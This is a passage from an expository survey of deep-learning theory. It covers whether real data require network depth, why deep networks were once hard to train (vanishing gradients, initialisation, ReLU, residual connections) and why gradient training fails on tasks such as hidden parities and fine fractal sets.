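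## Whether patterns in real data call for depth

The proofs so far concern specially chosen functions, and real tasks such as recognising a face or predicting the next word might be different. Those who expect real tasks to need depth usually cite composition. Objects consist of parts, which consist of edges, and sentences consist of phrases, which consist of words.

### Functions built from small parts

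Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, turned this idea into a theorem. It concerns functions such as

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))),

a tree in which every function takes only two inputs. Each of these small functions must have continuous derivatives up to order m, and its largest value and the largest values of its derivatives must add up to at most 1. If the activation function is smooth and not a polynomial, a deep network with the same tree shape can stay within an error ε of f, using a number of neurons of order

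(d − 1)·ε^(−2/m).

For functions of d inputs with the same smoothness m but no known structure, a network with one hidden layer is guaranteed to reach error ε with on the order of ε^(−d/m) neurons. If d = 8, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, then, ignoring constants, 70 neurons are enough for the tree, while the general guarantee requires 10,000. With 16 inputs, the figures are 150 and 100 million.

The proof gives each of the d − 1 small functions its own group of neurons. Approximating a function of two inputs takes about ε^(−2/m) neurons, however large d is. The limit on the derivatives keeps errors from being magnified as they pass up the tree, so the output for eight inputs is off by at most about three times the error of one group. The network can have extra connections as long as it includes those of the tree.

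The saving depends on the functions being fairly rough. With m = 8 instead of 2, the same formulas give 12 neurons for the tree and 10 for one hidden layer.

The general guarantee cannot be improved much for the whole class of smooth functions. Mukherjee and Talukdar credit Hrushikesh Mhaskar with showing in 1996 that one hidden layer already achieves the best possible error for functions with a given number of derivatives. But tree-shaped functions are only a small part of that class, and for them ε^(−d/m) is only an upper bound, so some need far fewer neurons. The sum of eight inputs is a tree of two-input additions, and two ReLU neurons in one hidden layer compute it exactly. Parity, a tree of exclusive-ors, also needs only one small hidden layer. Showing that depth is necessary requires a separate proof for each function or family, such as the one theorists have for products of many numbers.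 Poggio and colleagues acknowledge having no such proof for one of their own examples, a polynomial raised to the 1,024th power.

They also warn against calling images compositional, because the theorem is about the function that takes an image to an answer. Different questions about the same photograph can require very different functions. Computing its average brightness takes only a sum, which needs no hidden layer, while finding a face in it may well take several steps.

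One suggestion is that the questions people care about have this tree-like form because physical processes are local at every scale, from atoms to clouds. Poggio and colleagues found this unconvincing, because simple local rules can simulate any computation, including ones with no short solution. They conjectured instead, also without proof, that the brain's wiring is local and that we therefore ask questions that suit local, layered algorithms.

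*On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) cites Poggio's more general answer that all efficiently computable functions are "compositionally sparse", meaning they are built from parts that each have few inputs. This is plausible, since any program that runs in a reasonable time can be rewritten as a circuit of two-input logic gates. But addition and parity are compositionally sparse too, so we cannot use this property to identify which tasks are hard for a shallow network.

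### Artificial data with known rules

Nobody knows the exact rules by which photographs or sentences are composed, so researchers have tested the argument on data whose rules they set themselves. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model for this purpose in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. Its data are structured like a picture whose class determines a few large features, such as a face, a body and a background, each made up of smaller ones. The features are arbitrary symbols, and a program chooses the rules at random.

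A small version has two classes and three symbols at each level. A rule replaces a class with a pair of symbols, and further rules replace each symbol with a pair from the level below. After three levels there are eight symbols, which form the network's input. Each class or symbol has three possible replacements, which Cagnetta and colleagues call synonyms. Generating one input takes seven choices (1 + 2 + 4), so each class has 3⁷ = 2,187 different inputs. No pair can come from two different classes or symbols, so the input always determines the class. The network is trained only on inputs and their class labels, and must then classify new inputs.

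Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs as training examples, even to reach an error of 70% of the chance level. For deep networks with a hidden layer for each level of rules, the number of examples that brought the error below a tenth of the chance level was about

c·k^L,

where c is the number of classes, k the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. The table works this out for c = k = 8, with eight symbols at each level.

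| Levels of rules | Symbols in an input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

These figures are numbers of training examples, whereas the theorems are about numbers of neurons. The shallow networks were wide enough to fit their training data perfectly, and widening them further did not help, so their weakness was in generalisation. The evidence for shallow networks is also narrower, because Cagnetta and colleagues tested them only on inputs of four symbols, with vocabularies of different sizes. The exponential growth in examples needed for longer inputs is therefore an extrapolation.

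Most of the deep networks were convolutional, with connections that matched the pairs in the data. But deep fully connected networks gave similar results without that built-in match, so depth itself made a difference in this task.

### How the deep networks solve it

A network could simplify the problem by recognising synonyms and replacing each pair of input symbols with the symbol that generated it. Repeating this step reduces an input of eight symbols to four, then two, and finally to the class.

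Cagnetta and colleagues checked for this by swapping pairs in the input for their synonyms and measuring how much each layer's output changed. In trained networks, swaps at the lowest level hardly changed the outputs from the second layer on, and swaps one level higher hardly changed them from the third layer on. This insensitivity appeared at the same number of training examples as the drop in error.

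The number c·k^L is roughly the sample size at which the signal that identifies synonyms is as large as the noise. Within any class, synonyms occur as often as each other, so a learner with enough examples can recognise them by counting. With eight classes, eight synonyms and three levels, c·k^L is 4,096. Over all possible inputs, the frequency of a given pair in a given class typically differs from the average by about 35%. In a sample of 4,096 inputs, each pair occurs about eight times in each class at a given position, and a count of eight has a random error of about 1/√8, also 35%. With fewer examples, the noise hides the differences that separate synonyms from other pairs.

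Depth does not help without these differences. When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every pair equally common in every class, deep convolutional networks performed close to chance, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. These tasks are just as compositional as the others, and parity is the simplest of them. Deep networks also failed in the kernel regime described earlier, where hidden neurons keep their random features. So composition helps only if networks can identify the parts from simple statistics and change their features during training.

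Cagnetta and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how many examples a network needs to learn CIFAR-10. With 10 classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it gives between 1,250 and about 34,000, which they consider comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak evidence because the numbers of levels and synonyms in photographs are guesses. With 15 synonyms, adding a fourth level would raise the estimate to about half a million.

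### From class labels to text

Language models learn from unlabeled text by predicting the next token. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) adapted the model to this task by having networks predict the last symbol of a sequence.

Here too the tree makes the problem smaller. When symbols branch into pairs over four levels, a sequence has 16 symbols, but five hidden symbols or neighbours contain everything that the first 15 reveal about the last. During training, the loss of four-layer transformers fell in steps. At each step the network began to use a context twice as long, which corresponds to one more level of the tree. In real text, some words are much more common than others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) found that when the rules have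 such uneven frequencies, the long-run rate at which next-token prediction improves still depends only on the hierarchy.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, looked at what each layer of such a transformer represents. They used five levels of rules, sequences of 32 symbols and a transformer with five blocks. After the first block, every second position encoded the hidden symbol that had generated the latest pair. After the second block, every fourth position encoded the symbol one level higher. Later blocks matched the levels less closely, and the third already contained part of what the researchers expected only in the fourth. Because the transformer had one block for each level, the experiment doesn't show whether fewer blocks would have been enough.

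Extending the argument from these sequences to real language is harder. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast a language model's loss falls as its training text grows. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens in real corpora fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The predictions closely matched experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a language model, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. However, the formula does not assume that text has a tree structure, so its success is not evidence of one.

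### Features inside trained networks

The best-known evidence for composition in real data comes from image networks. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised the patterns that activate neurons in different layers of a convolutional network. Neurons near the input responded to simple features such as edges, and those in later layers to more abstract ones such as faces. Other measurements support this by showing that later layers in trained image networks react less to small deformations that leave a picture's content unchanged.

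This shows how deep networks recognise objects, but not that every network has to do it this way. Part of the progression follows from how the neurons are connected. If each neuron is connected to a 3×3 patch of the layer before, and neighbouring patches are two positions apart, a neuron in the first layer depends on 3×3 pixels of the image. In the next three layers this grows to 7×7, 15×15 and 31×31. A neuron in the first layer depends on too few pixels to detect a face, even if doing so would be useful.

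The patterns that activate a neuron most strongly also describe it incompletely, because they don't show which changes in the input don't affect it. The synonym test measures this directly, but it needs data with known rules.

For text, Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how long features stay active in five open language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. They identified the features with sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activity into many parts, few of which are active at once. Features in later layers typically stayed active over more consecutive tokens, though this levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Most of the increase disappeared when they shuffled the tokens' positions, so it was not simply due to later features being active more often.

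This fits the idea that later layers represent topics and other content that spans longer stretches of text. But the features that sparse autoencoders find are only a rough proxy for the unknown hidden structure of language, and they leave part of each layer's activity unexplained. A feature may also persist without the network having built it from smaller parts.

### Local connections and shared weights

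The deep convolutional networks that succeed on images differ from a shallow fully connected network in depth, local connections and shared weights, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of depth.

Poggio and colleagues tried to separate the effects of local connections and shared weights on CIFAR-10. They trained two networks with four convolutional layers each, but gave one network separate weights at every position. They compared these with fully connected networks that had one or four hidden layers of 512 neurons. Both locally connected networks were clearly more accurate than either fully connected one. Even without shared weights, the local network had at most about a million parameters, while the fully connected network with one hidden layer had about 1.6 million. Poggio and colleagues concluded that the main advantage of convolutional networks is local connections at every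 level, and that shared weights matter less. Four fully connected layers did not match the accuracy of the local networks, which agrees with the experiments of Urban and colleagues, where extra layers helped little without convolution.

Locality and depth are hard to separate completely because local connections make multiple layers necessary. With 3×3 patches, a neuron can't depend on nearly the whole of a 32×32 picture until the fourth layer. A network with one such layer can only add up evidence from separate patches. This is a good reason to make convolutional networks deep, but it is weak evidence that the task itself requires depth. Ba and Caruana's speech mimic, which had a single wide layer and no local connections, nearly matched a convolutional network.

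Shared weights matter more when examples are scarce. Cagnetta and colleagues compared convolutional networks with transformers of the same depth in their 2025 paper on artificial languages. If the same rules apply everywhere in a sequence, a convolutional network's shared weights let it learn them at one position and use them at all the others. For sequences with 16 symbols at each level and four synonyms, their theory predicts that discovering the third level takes about 22,000 examples with shared weights and 350,000 without. The measured loss curves followed the predicted rates.

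They then removed the weight sharing from the convolutional network but kept its local connections. The loss of this modified network fell through its first two steps as quickly as the original's. It needed noticeably more training for the third step and still more for the fourth, and from there its curve had the same shape as the transformer's. Since depth was the same throughout, the original network's faster learning at the later stages came mainly from shared weights. This doesn't contradict Poggio and colleagues, whose theorem is about the size of the network, not the number of examples.

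### Varying depth in text models

Transformers allow a cleaner comparison because every block can combine information from any earlier positions in the text, so a shallow transformer has access to as much of the context as a deep one. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, trained transformers with 1 to 12 blocks on TinyStories and compared them at equal parameter counts, context lengths and numbers of training steps. With a context of up to 32 tokens, shallow models soon stopped improving as they got larger, while deeper ones reached a lower loss.

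Of the experiments here, this one gives the most direct evidence that depth helps with predicting text. But it used only short contexts and simple stories generated by a language model, and training all the networks for the same number of steps may have favored some depths over others.

Das and colleagues used the same experiments to test whether a fixed tree describes text well. They built a model that merges neighbouring tokens in pairs, then merges the results, and so on, which takes five levels for 32 tokens. With contexts of up to about eight tokens, the tree model predicted the next token about as well as the best available estimate of what is possible, and better than the shallow transformers. With longer contexts, it did worse than the deep transformers. This may be because text does not follow a fixed tree or, as Das and colleagues point out, because their training method for the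 new model is worse.

The shape of the tree made little difference to the final loss, which was nearly the same for seven different arrangements of the merges. The best results for two of them were 1.85 and 1.81 nats per token, a smaller gap than that caused by removing a standard component such as the residual connections. When the model could select from 36,720 shapes, it mostly used a few, but which ones depended on the random starting point.

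Cagnetta and colleagues noted in 2025 that in earlier studies, language models trained on sentences that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a simpler one without hierarchy did not consistently learn the hierarchical rule. This was true of both recurrent networks and transformers.

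## Whether deep networks take too long to train

For about twenty years, training networks with more than a few hidden layers seemed impractical, even for tasks that benefit from depth. The difficulty came from backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, which starts with the error at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. At each layer it multiplies the gradient by the weights and by the slope of the activation function, so the gradient at the first layer contains one such factor for every layer it has crossed.

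Most networks of the 1980s and 1990s used the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains its appeal by its resemblance to a biological neuron, which either fires or stays silent. Its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is never more than 0.25. If the gradient crosses ten layers of one neuron each and every weight is 1, it shrinks to at most

0.25^10 = 1/1,048,576

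of its original size, or about a millionth. This is the best case, in which every neuron's sum is exactly 0. If every sum is 4, the slope is about 0.018, and ten layers leave only about 3 × 10^(−18). Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the first layers would hardly move while the last ones learned.

Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem, the vanishing gradient, in his 1991 diploma thesis. His later paper *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* (1998) explains why the obvious repairs fail. A weight above 4 could make up for a slope of 0.25, but a larger weight also increases the neuron's sum, which moves the neuron to a flatter part of the curve. For example, if a neuron has no bias and its only input is 0.5, the product of weight and slope peaks at about 0.45, when the weight is about 3, and then falls towards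 zero. Adding neurons creates more paths for the gradient, but their contributions can have opposite signs and cancel. Raising the learning rate enlarges the changes to all layers by the same factor, so the first layers still change just as slowly relative to the last. Where the factors exceed 1, the gradient can explode instead, as when ten factors of 2 multiply it by 1,024.

Hochreiter studied recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every time step, so a delay of ten steps works like ten layers. In one task, the network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence to predict the last. A standard gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of trials with a delay of four steps, after about a million training sequences, but it never succeeded with a delay of ten steps, even after five million. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi,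 1994) identified a trade-off behind such failures. To hold a value despite noise, a network has to damp small disturbances at every step, but this damping also shrinks the gradient.

### Why practitioners stayed shallow

In the 1990s, one hidden layer was the sensible choice, because it was enough in principle by the universal approximation theorem and experience with more layers was discouraging. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a network with three hidden layers to read handwritten ZIP codes, but according to *Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2015), training was too slow for them to add more layers or tackle harder problems. In *Backpropagation neural nets with one and two hidden layers*, De Villiers and Barnard (1993) compared the two designs on many artificial data sets and found that networks with two hidden layers were more likely to get stuck in bad local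 minima, which are poor solutions that any small change makes worse.

Support vector machines, a type of kernel machine, avoided this difficulty because their training is a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one. They were also accurate, and many researchers saw little reason to struggle with deep networks. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a history of neural networks in astronomy, describes a widespread belief that training very deep networks from scratch by backpropagation was impossible.

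### Four remedies

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) avoided the long chain of factors by training one layer at a time. Each layer learns without labels to model the patterns in the outputs of the layer below, so no learning signal has to cross more than one layer of weights. A slower procedure then adjusts all the layers together, starting from weights that already respond to useful patterns. The network had three hidden layers and misread 1.25% of the MNIST test digits. The best support vector machine misread 1.4%, and networks trained by ordinary backpropagation misread 1.53% with one hidden layer and 1.51% with two. The deep network had at least matched these shallower methods, though its lead over the support vector machine was only 15 digits out of 10,000 and training took about a week.

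Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, asked why ordinary training from random weights worked so poorly. A neuron with n inputs adds up n products of an input and a weight, so each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by about n times the variance of the weights. Researchers usually drew the weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes this factor ⅓. After ten layers, the variance is 1/59,049 of what it was, and the gradient shrinks in the same way as it passes backward through the layers. Glorot and Bengio widened the range to ±√6/√(n + m), where m is the number of neurons in the layer, which makes the factor 1 when all layers have the same width.

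They tested this on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. They used tanh neurons as well as sigmoid neurons. A tanh neuron's output runs from −1 to 1, and its slope at zero is 1. Shapeset is a set of artificial pictures, each with one or two simple shapes, and the network has to identify which of nine combinations a picture contains.

| Test error | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
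| Sigmoid, usual starting weights | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% |
| Tanh, usual starting weights | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.9% |
| Tanh, rescaled starting weights | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% |

On Shapeset, the sigmoid network did little better than guessing. Early in training, the outputs of its last hidden layer fell to nearly 0, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so hardly any gradient reached the layers below. A network with four hidden layers eventually recovered, but one with five never did. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the random features at first act as noise in the output layer's predictions, so training pushes them towards zero. This is harmless for tanh neurons because tanh is steepest at zero.

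They also found that, with the usual starting weights, all layers have similar gradients at the start of training, and that these gradients are smaller in deeper networks. This complicates the idea that only the early layers stop learning. A weight's gradient is the backward signal multiplied by the input the weight receives. The backward signal is weakest in the early layers, but the inputs are weakest in the late ones, so the two effects cancel.

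ReLU neurons removed the factor of 0.25. Their slope is 1 for positive sums, so an active neuron passes the gradient on without shrinking it. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot and colleagues found that with large labelled data sets, deep ReLU networks reached their best accuracy without any layer-by-layer pretraining. A year later, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* combined ReLU with graphics processors (GPUs), which can do thousands of a layer's multiplications at once. Its network, AlexNet, had seven hidden layers and 60 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, a smaller ReLU network reached a training error of 25% six times as fast as the same network with tanh neurons.

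Well-chosen starting weights keep signals at a reasonable size only until training changes those weights. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, corrects the size throughout training. It takes each neuron's weighted input sums for the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues credit better starting weights and normalisation with making networks of tens of layers trainable. They also list results for GoogLeNet, a leading network of 2014, and for a later version with batch normalisation. GoogLeNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 7.89% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 5.81% for the later version, though other changes may have contributed to the improvement.

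### Deeper networks with a higher training error

With these remedies in place, He and colleagues ran into another obstacle. They trained "plain" convolutional networks, which simply stack layers, on CIFAR-10. The network with 56 layers had a higher error than the one with 20, and not only on test images but also on the images it was trained on. Overfitting would have lowered the training error. (These counts include the output layer, so a 56-layer network has 55 hidden layers.)

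The larger network can represent everything the smaller one can. If we copy the 20 trained layers and let the other 36 pass their input on unchanged, the training error is the same as the smaller network's. Training failed to find this solution or anything as good, so the failure, which Kaiming He and colleagues called degradation, was one of optimisation. On ImageNet, a plain network with 34 layers had a higher training error than one with 18 throughout training, and training for three times as long did not solve the problem.

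Vanishing gradients probably did not make the deep plain networks hard to train. The networks used batch normalisation, and He and colleagues measured the gradients and found that they had not vanished. They conjectured that the error of deep plain networks falls exponentially slowly, but did not explain why.

Their solution was to add a path around every two or three layers. If x is the input of such a block and F(x) is what its layers compute, the block outputs

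x + F(x).

To pass its input x on unchanged, a plain block has to learn weights that reproduce x, whereas a residual block only has to make F zero. The extra path has no parameters and adds almost no computation, so He and colleagues could compare plain and residual networks of the same size. The table gives their errors on ImageNet, averaged over ten crops of each image.

| Layers | Plain network | Residual network | Multiply-adds per picture |
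|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% | 1.8 billion |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% | 3.6 billion |
| 50 | not reported | 22.85% | 3.8 billion |
| 101 | not reported | 21.75% | 7.6 billion |
| 152 | not reported | 21.43% | 11.3 billion |

At 18 layers, the extra paths made training faster but hardly changed the final error. They also made the 34-layer network clearly more accurate than the 18-layer one, whereas without them it was slightly less accurate. Some of the improvement from 34 to 50 layers may come from a different block design, but the three deepest networks share one design, and their accuracy still rose with depth. The last 51 layers improved accuracy by only about a third of a percentage point.

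On CIFAR-10, the error of residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110 (the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61%). A plain 110-layer network had an error above 60%. Kaiming He and colleagues also trained a 1,202-layer residual network to a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was higher than the 110-layer residual network's.

A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-five error of 3.57%. The winning error was 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won, according to *Deep Residual Learning* (2015), a presentation of the 2015 results.

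Residual connections do not always fully remove degradation. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison with simplified networks and a fixed number of passes through the data. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.54 in plain networks and by 1.51 in residual ones. The plain figure may exaggerate the effect of depth, because the 44-layer plain network trained only when its learning rate was one-tenth of that used for the others.

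### What the identity path does to the gradient

Suppose that each layer takes one number and returns one number, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the slopes of three layers. In a plain network, the gradient at the input is the gradient at the output multiplied by a₁a₂a₃. In a residual network, the identity path adds 1 to each slope, so the factor is

(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)(1 + a₃) = 1 + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃ + a₁a₂a₃.

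A residual network adds each layer's input to its output. If each of ten layers has slope 0.1, a plain network multiplies the gradient by 0.1^10, or 10^(−10), while a residual network multiplies it by (1 + 0.1)^10, or about 2.6. Expanding the second product gives a sum that starts with 1, and that term comes from the path that bypasses every layer.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived the general form. The output of the last block is the input plus the sum of all the corrections F, so if E is the error,

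∂E/∂x₀ = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂(F₀ + … + F_{L−1})/∂x₀).

The gradient vanishes only if the second term in the brackets is −1, and that term is unlikely to be −1 for every example in a batch.

To test the explanation, they weakened the identity path in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks. If every block halves its input before adding the correction, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.5^54, or about 6 × 10^(−17). This network failed, with a test error above 20%. When they also halved the corrections, the error was 12.35%, almost twice the original network's 6.61%. Replacing the identity path with a small learned layer gave 12.22%. That layer could have learned to pass its input through unchanged, yet the training error rose, so this too was a failure of optimisation rather than representation.

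The original design had a similar flaw. It applied a ReLU after each addition, which cut off negative values on the main path. Moving the ReLU and the normalisation inside the block reduced the CIFAR-10 error of a 1,001-layer network from 7.61% to 4.92%. Better regularisation may account for part of the improvement, but the training loss also fell much faster.

Each of the eight terms above can also be read as a route that passes through some layers and skips the rest. A network with 54 blocks has 2^54 such routes, and most of them pass through about half of the blocks. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017) reports the view that a residual network behaves like a collection of much shallower networks. If so, residual connections make deep networks trainable partly by making them effectively shallower. This fits a 2015 measurement in which each layer changed the signal less in deeper residual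 networks.

### Operations and elapsed time

A deeper network does not necessarily need more operations than a shallower one. VGG-19, an earlier 19-layer network, takes 19.6 billion multiply-adds per picture, while the 152-layer residual network takes 11.3 billion because its layers are thinner.

Elapsed time is different because the layers run one after another, first forwards and then in reverse for backpropagation. The 1,001-layer network took about 27 hours to train on two GPUs, or about 1.5 seconds for each of its 64,000 updates. Splitting the examples among more GPUs would not remove the wait for successive layers. Kaiming He and colleagues gave each GPU half of every batch, and both still had to work through all 1,001 layers.

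The 40-layer wide residual network described earlier trained eight times as fast as the 1,001-layer network. The layer sizes imply about 1.3 billion multiply-adds per picture for the wide network and 1.5 billion for the deeper one, so the difference in operations explains only a small part of the speedup. The rest probably arises because a thin layer processing a tiny picture has too few operations to keep a GPU fully busy.

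Depth slows training less when each layer has more computation to do. On ImageNet, whose pictures are much larger, a 200-layer residual network took about three weeks to train on eight GPUs. Kaiming He and colleagues considered this on par with the training time of the VGG networks, although they did not compare the two on the same hardware.

### What limits very deep networks now

Vanishing gradients are no longer the main barrier. In *Training (very) deep ResNets*, Peyré (2026) considers residual networks in which each of L blocks divides its correction by L. If the slope of the undivided correction is at most K, the gradient can grow by at most a factor of (1 + K/L)^L, which is less than e^K. When L is greater than K, the gradient also keeps at least a fraction (1 − K/L)^L of its size, which approaches e^(−K) as L grows. With K = 1, the factor stays between about 0.37 and 2.72 for any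 large L. With K = 10, the upper limit is about 22,000, so the guarantee is useful only when K is small. Many practical networks also do not divide by L, so these bounds do not cover them.

These limits on the gradient as it passes between layers do not guarantee that training will find good parameters. Peyré gives an example that has no bad local minima but does have a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero although some directions lead downhill. For instance, if every layer multiplies its input by 1 + z/L, where z is a complex number shared by all L layers, the whole network multiplies by (1 + z/L)^L. With eight layers and a target of size 1, eight perfect solutions lie on a circle around the saddle at z = −8, where every layer outputs zero. Halfway between the saddle and a solution, the output changes by only 1/128 as much as z does. With 64 layers, it changes by only about 10^(−19)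 as much, so training that strayed into this region would practically stop. A network that starts near z = 0, where each layer passes its input on almost unchanged, begins far from the saddle.

Very deep networks also need their training settings chosen more carefully. The 110-layer network of 2015 had to train at a tenth of the usual learning rate for about the first 400 updates, and the best learning rate can change with depth.

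The time and memory that depth requires have no comparable fix. Backpropagation uses the outputs of every layer, so training has to store them or compute them again. Layers also have to run one after another, which causes a delay every time someone uses the finished model, as well as during training.

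## Whether training finds the functions that need depth

Residual connections and normalisation keep the gradient from vanishing. Training can still fail, because the gradient may contain almost no information about the function the network has to learn. Parity is the standard example. A small network can compute the parity of all its input bits, but suppose the label is the parity of only some of the bits and we don't know which. With d bits, there are 2^d possible subsets.

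Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network on this task with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, several times more than any of these parities requires. The network learned less in a fixed number of steps as the number of bits grew, and at about 30 bits it did no better than guessing.

On this task, a nearly correct function is no more accurate than guessing. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1 to 10 and the network has found the parity of bits 1 to 9. Its answer is right when bit 10 is 0 and wrong when bit 10 is 1, so it is right half the time. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs.

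The gradient therefore barely depends on the subset. For the squared error, the derivative with respect to a weight is proportional to the average of

(p(x) − h(x)) · g(x),

where p(x) is the network's output, h(x) is the correct label (+1 or −1), and g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the average of h(x)·g(x) depends on the subset. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the squares of these averages for all 2^d subsets add up to at most the average of g(x)². For a typical subset, the square is thus at most 1/2^d of that average. Over all the weights, the variance of the gradient from one subset to another is at most

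G² / 2^d,

where G² is a bound on the average squared length of the output's gradient. With 30 bits, the gradients for different subsets typically differ by no more than about G/33,000. This holds for every architecture, so adding layers does not help.

The examples do contain enough information to identify the subset. Each one gives a linear equation about it in arithmetic modulo 2, and ordinary elimination can solve these equations with slightly more than d examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that an uninformative average gradient does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, must fail, because the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual inputs. However, the known constructions rely on highly unusual networks and starting weights. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*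 (2025) extends the result about uninformative gradients to many other families of nearly unrelated functions, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned. In October 2026, *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* still described parities as beyond efficient gradient-based learning, while calling the usual theoretical model of such training heuristic.

### Coarse and fine details

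Training can fail to find parity, but parity needs only one small hidden layer, so this failure doesn't show how trainability relates to depth. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, studied functions that do need depth. Their construction starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and removes its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on, leaving 2^n pieces after n rounds. Points in these pieces are positive examples and points in the gaps are negative ones, with equal numbers of each.

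A deep network can fold the pieces on top of one another, as in the sawtooth. For n rounds, this takes 2n hidden layers of 10 neurons each, whereas a single hidden layer needs at least 2^(n−1) neurons if there are examples in the smallest gaps. With 20 rounds, the deep network uses 400 neurons and the single hidden layer needs more than half a million.

How well a shallower network can do depends on which gaps contain the negative examples. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz define the approximation curve, P(j), as the accuracy of a classifier that applies only the first j rounds and accepts every point that survives them. If there are five rounds and the negative examples are spread evenly over them, P rises from 60% after one round to 70%, 80%, 90% and finally 100%. If all the negative examples lie in the gaps of the last round, P stays at 50% for four rounds and then jumps to 100%.

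Their theorem concerns a network with L hidden layers of k neurons, small random weights and biases of ½. With probability at least 1 − δ, no weight has a derivative larger than

5(P(j) − ½)

at the start of training, for any round j before the last that is greater than log(4(L + 1)k²/δ) / log(3/2). For example, take 50 rounds with all negative examples in the last gaps, and a network with 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons. This network is large enough to represent the set exactly. But for j = 49, P(j) is ½, so with a probability of at least 99% the gradient is exactly zero.

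In the proof, the pieces remaining after j rounds cover only (2/3)^j of the interval, so probably no randomly placed neuron switches on or off inside them. The network is then linear on each piece. In the example, each piece contains as many positive as negative points, with the same average position, so their effects on every weight cancel.

The theorem covers only the starting weights and the exact average gradient. Training on a finite sample would move the weights, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that it is very unlikely to reach a good solution because the loss is so flat almost everywhere. In the 50-round example, the pieces are only about 10^(−24) wide, which is too narrow for standard 64-bit arithmetic.

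They conjectured that the problem is general. If some deep network can represent a task perfectly, but the error of shallower networks gets exponentially close to that of guessing as their depth decreases, then gradient-based training of the deep network will fail with high probability.

Their experiments used two-dimensional fractals with five rounds and 50,000 training examples. The table gives the best test accuracy over several widths. "Coarse" means the negative examples are spread evenly over the rounds, and "fine" is the distribution most concentrated on small details.

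| Fractal | 1 hidden layer, coarse | 5 hidden layers, coarse | 5 hidden layers, fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Two-dimensional Cantor set | 74% | 99% | 78% |
| Pentaflake | 76% | 90% | 56% |

Depth helped on all three coarse versions, but fine details made the last two much harder. The triangle may be an exception because it has only 3⁵ = 243 pieces, compared with 1,024 and 3,125 for the others. Optimisation may not explain the whole drop. The network may also have had too few examples of the small gaps, since 50,000 examples give the pentaflake only about 16 per piece.

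### The functions that separate depths best

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved part of the conjecture for a much broader class of functions. They showed that if even extremely wide networks with two hidden layers cannot beat a constant guess by even a small margin, gradient descent on a deeper network barely reduces the loss in any polynomial number of steps. The margin may shrink as the problem size n grows, but no faster than a fixed power of 1/n.

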